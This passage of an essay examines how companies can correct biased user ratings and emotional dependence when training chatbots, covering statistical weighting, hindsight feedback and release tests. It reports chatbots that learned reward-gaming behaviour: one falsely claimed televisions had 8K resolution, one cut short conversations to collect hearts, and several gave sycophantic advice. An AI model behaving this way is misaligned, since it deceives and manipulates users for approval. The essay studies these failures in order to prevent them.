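Weighting was almost perfect when only the topic affected who responded, but poor once satisfaction did. The selection model did better because the researchers had given it rough estimates of the click rates, about 7% for satisfied users and about two and a half times that for dissatisfied users. Similar models without that information were off by 22 to 33 points in the 10-times case. The paper says that a company can get these figures from its own feedback, but this seems too optimistic. Counting thumbs-downs doesn't show what share of dissatisfied users clicked unless the company also knows how many users were dissatisfied.

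The assumption that unhappy users click more could also be backwards for dependent users. In the example with 100 clicks, a company that relied on this assumption could report 80% satisfaction when only 20% of users were satisfied. It would do better to estimate the response rates from a survey of randomly chosen users in which nearly everyone replies.

Some companies would like to avoid asking at all and learn from what users do. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, studied signals such as copying an answer. A user who doesn't copy an answer may dislike it, or may like it and have no reason to copy it. Their method estimates the chance of each. Suppose a user has a 60% chance of liking an answer and a 10% chance of being in a situation where they would copy an answer they liked. If they don't copy it, the chance that they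 liked it is still

(0.6 × 0.9) / (1 - 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 57%

Training then treats the answer as 57% liked, whereas Meta's scheme recorded every answer without a heart as a 0. Wang and colleagues proved that their method is unbiased if it estimates these chances correctly. This is hard, because a 6% copying rate could mean that users have a 60% chance of liking an answer and a 10% chance of copying one they like, or a 10% chance of liking it and a 60% chance of copying it if they do. They tested the method by simulating users' actions on public datasets. The method also wouldn't help with the cleaner, who would copy bad tax advice into her return as readily as good advice.

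### Allowing for lenient raters

Statisticians who study exams have a standard way to allow for strict and lenient markers, the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people and language models that scored summaries from 1 to 5. For any two neighbouring scores, the model says:

log(chance of higher score / chance of lower score) = quality - severity - difficulty - threshold

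In this model, each rater has a severity, each criterion, such as accuracy or style, has a difficulty, and each step on the scale has a threshold. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a model from the same family to judgements of whether comments are hateful, where raters differ in how bad a comment must be before they call it hateful.

For a thumbs rating, the Rasch model needs only the answer's quality and the rater's severity. In the earlier leniency example, warm answers looked better than plain ones only because their raters were more lenient. The model would give the lenient users a severity of -1 and correctly give both kinds of answer the same quality.

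It could do so because both groups had rated both kinds of answer. Real users rate only their own conversations, so if the cleaner gives only thumbs-up ratings, she may be lenient or may be getting good answers. A company could find out which by asking a sample of users to rate the same few prepared answers. Using prepared answers would also avoid showing anyone's private conversation to a stranger.

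The usual models also assume that a rater is equally severe about everything. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that this may be unrealistic, and that the models ignore the order in which a person gives ratings. Both problems matter for dependent users, who may be lenient only when rating reassuring responses and may grow more lenient over a year of use.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* adjusts for each comparison separately. It multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number r, which stands for how reliably the person's choice reflects their interests:

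P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-r(uA-uB)))

An r of 0 means the choice is no better than a coin toss. When a language model flags a choice as possibly biased, it lowers r, and the choice moves the scores less. If A and B start with equal scores, a comparison with an r of 0.2 moves them a fifth as far as one with an r of 1.

This should help when sound comparisons outnumber suspect ones, but it treats bias as carelessness, whereas dependence may push everyone's choices the same way. If the language model gave every comparison between two answers an r of 0.2, a 52% win rate would imply a score gap five times as large as before, because under the formula, careless voters would produce even a slight majority only if the difference were big.

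### Rating answers after the consequences

Even perfect weights can't correct a rating that a user gave before learning of the harm. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested showing evaluators the consequences before they gave ratings. In the main setting, a simulated shopper with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asked a chatbot about three products whose full specifications only the chatbot could see. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, decided what to buy, and then judged which of two chatbots had served it better. For one set of training data it judged right after deciding, and for the other it first learned more about how the purchase had turned out.

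Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on 10,000 such comparisons. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did, and shoppers' satisfaction rose while their actual benefit fell. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on each kind of feedback. Participants rated the service before and after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. A purchase that missed the requirement scored -1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price.

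| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used ratings from the day of purchase would have found the two chatbots about equally good.

The researchers simulated consequences because real ones can take months to arrive. The simulator's input must exclude the chatbot's sales pitch, or a persuasive pitch could make the predicted outcome more favorable too. Liang and colleagues argue that if the pitch is excluded, even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no reason to mislead people, because misleading them can't improve the prediction. However, an inaccurate simulator can still teach the chatbot the wrong lesson, for example by predicting no fine because it lacks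 the tax rule.

The shoppers in this study had nothing at stake and no need of the chatbot afterwards, so the study tested the value of hindsight and is weak evidence about dependence. If the cleaner rated the advice after the fine, she might still blame an obscure rule rather than the chatbot. It would be better for someone who doesn't rely on the chatbot to judge the advice and its outcome together. This is fairly easy for advice about a television or a tax return, but much harder for advice to leave a husband, because a simulator would have to invent years of someone's life and then decide whether they were happy.

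### Capping the weight of ratings

A company can also give biased ratings less weight. Han and colleagues found that when Meta raised the weight on predicted hearts from 0.1 to 0.3, the loss in helpfulness grew from 4% to 16%. The biggest gains in hearts came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where emotional dependence seems most likely.

The model also learned to say goodbye more often, because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. A lower weight reduced this behaviour but didn't prevent it. The share of the model's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% at the lower weight and to 2.8% at the higher one. At the higher weight, the model sometimes tried to end conversations that the user hadn't finished.

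Han and colleagues suggest a firmer limit, rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for predicted hearts, while a reliance-building one scores 0.5 and 1. If the company adds the scores with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.1 for hearts, the frank answer wins by 0.58 to 0.45. If it raises the weight on hearts to 0.3, the reliance-building answer wins by 0.65 to 0.62. If it first rules out any answer below 0.7 for helpfulness, the frank answer wins at any weight on hearts. This cutoff protects users only from harms that lower the helpfulness score. Annotators who didn't know the tax rule might have given the cleaner's bad advice a 0.8.

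Meta chose heart reactions as a feedback signal partly because they predicted who would still be using the chatbot in the second week, but dependence can also keep people coming back.

For some subjects, a company can train without users' ratings. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic wrote artificial relationship problems in which the user pushes back, had Claude give two answers to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against the company's constitution. On a difficult test, the next model, Opus 4.7, gave sycophantic relationship advice about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that the models also differed in other ways.

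That test took real conversations in which an older model had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button, and checked whether the new model would change course. A thumbs-up also shares the conversation, so conversations that users rated highly for flattery can be used in a test that penalises it.

### Blocking a release that users like

OpenAI had promised to block releases for bad behaviour, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports that both new models did slightly worse on the emotional-reliance test than their immediate predecessors. OpenAI released them anyway and said it was investigating.

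That may have been reasonable. The test uses deliberately difficult conversations, and GPT-5.1 Thinking had improved in early measurements on real users. GPT-5.1 Instant also did better than a version from August, though not as well as the one from October. But a company that accepts a slight decline with each release can end up with a model much worse than its best one. It could avoid this by setting a minimum score before testing begins and comparing each candidate with the best earlier version.

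Such a rule is harder to apply to real conversations because seriously bad answers are rare. Suppose 80% of ratings are positive and one conversation in 1,000 contains a seriously bad answer. An A/B test needs about 25,000 ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in positive ratings to 81%. To have the same chance of detecting a 10% rise in bad answers, it needs about 1.6 million conversations in each group. A company that acts only on statistically clear results will therefore usually see the gain in popularity and miss the harm. OpenAI says its early measurements of emotional reliance had wide margins of error because such conversations are rare. A cautious rule would require evidence that harm hasn't risen by more than a set amount, instead of treating an unclear result as a pass.

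Release decisions also depend on which tests a company chooses. In a post on users' well-being, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored much lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations. But when Opus 4.5 took over real conversations in which an older model might have been sycophantic, it corrected course only 10% of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time because Anthropic had trained it to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive. Opus 4.5 would pass a release rule based on the first test, but a rule based on the second might block it and favour a model that pushes back too much.

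By September 2026, OpenAI had tests that could block a model even from use inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes them as part of its protection against harmful cyber actions, so they address a different danger from user dependence. The card also says the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. For users under 18, it reports a separate test of emotional reliance, on which GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor.

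### Overruling the people with most at stake

All of these methods let a company discount some users' feedback, and those users may be the ones with the most to lose. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had turned to it because they couldn't get or afford a professional. A company that discounted their ratings would be training its chatbot for people who can already get professional help.

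Inverse-propensity weighting in its basic form gives every user the same say, so this objection doesn't apply to it. If dependent users are 10% of users but supply 40% of comparisons, each of their comparisons counts for less because they submit more per person. The objection does apply if dependent users are 70% of users and the company still wants the frank answer to win, because it would have to give each of them less than a quarter of a vote.

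There is still a case for overruling users' feedback, because someone who praises bad tax advice doesn't want the fine it could lead to. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o update that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", and taking every click at face value is also an interpretation. But the company interpreting the feedback also profits from the result, and it could just as easily dismiss dependent users' complaints about a price rise as a symptom of their dependence.

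Dependent users are also sometimes right but outnumbered. In the earlier example of a warning about over-reliance, one user in ten gained 10 points from it and the others each lost 1. For the warning to win a vote, the vote of each user who needed it would have to carry more than nine times the weight of anyone else's. So the same group may deserve less weight on one question and far more on another, and the company can't tell from the ratings which question is which.

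It would usually be better to correct an answer's score than to give less weight to dependent users' ratings. If a tax adviser finds that an answer is wrong, the company can mark it down no matter who liked it. If a cleaner depends on the chatbot, her opinion of how it lays out her invoices, which she is well placed to judge, would still count in full. The company also wouldn't need to keep a list of dependent users, which it would probably get wrong and might be tempted to use for other things.

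Giving extra weight to dependent users' complaints is more appealing than discounting their praise, because it gives these users more influence. If they report 1% of harms and other users report 6%, each of their complaints represents six times as many harms as another user's. But the weighting also multiplies mistaken complaints. Suppose dependent users make 6 genuine complaints in about 10,000 conversations, and one harmless conversation in 2,000 leads to a mistaken complaint. That adds about 5 complaints, and the estimate rises from 600 harms to 1,100. Many complaints, like those of the #keep4o campaigners, also aren't about harm from the chatbot's answers.

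A company can avoid most of these problems by using the extra weight to decide which complaints to investigate first, instead of applying it directly to the reward. Investigating a mistaken complaint wastes an hour, while wrongly discounting sincere praise may lead the company to remove something that people rely on and can't get elsewhere. But if experts or later outcomes show that users praise wrong answers on some subject as warmly as right ones, the company should stop rewarding its model for their praise on that subject, whether or not those users depend on the chatbot.
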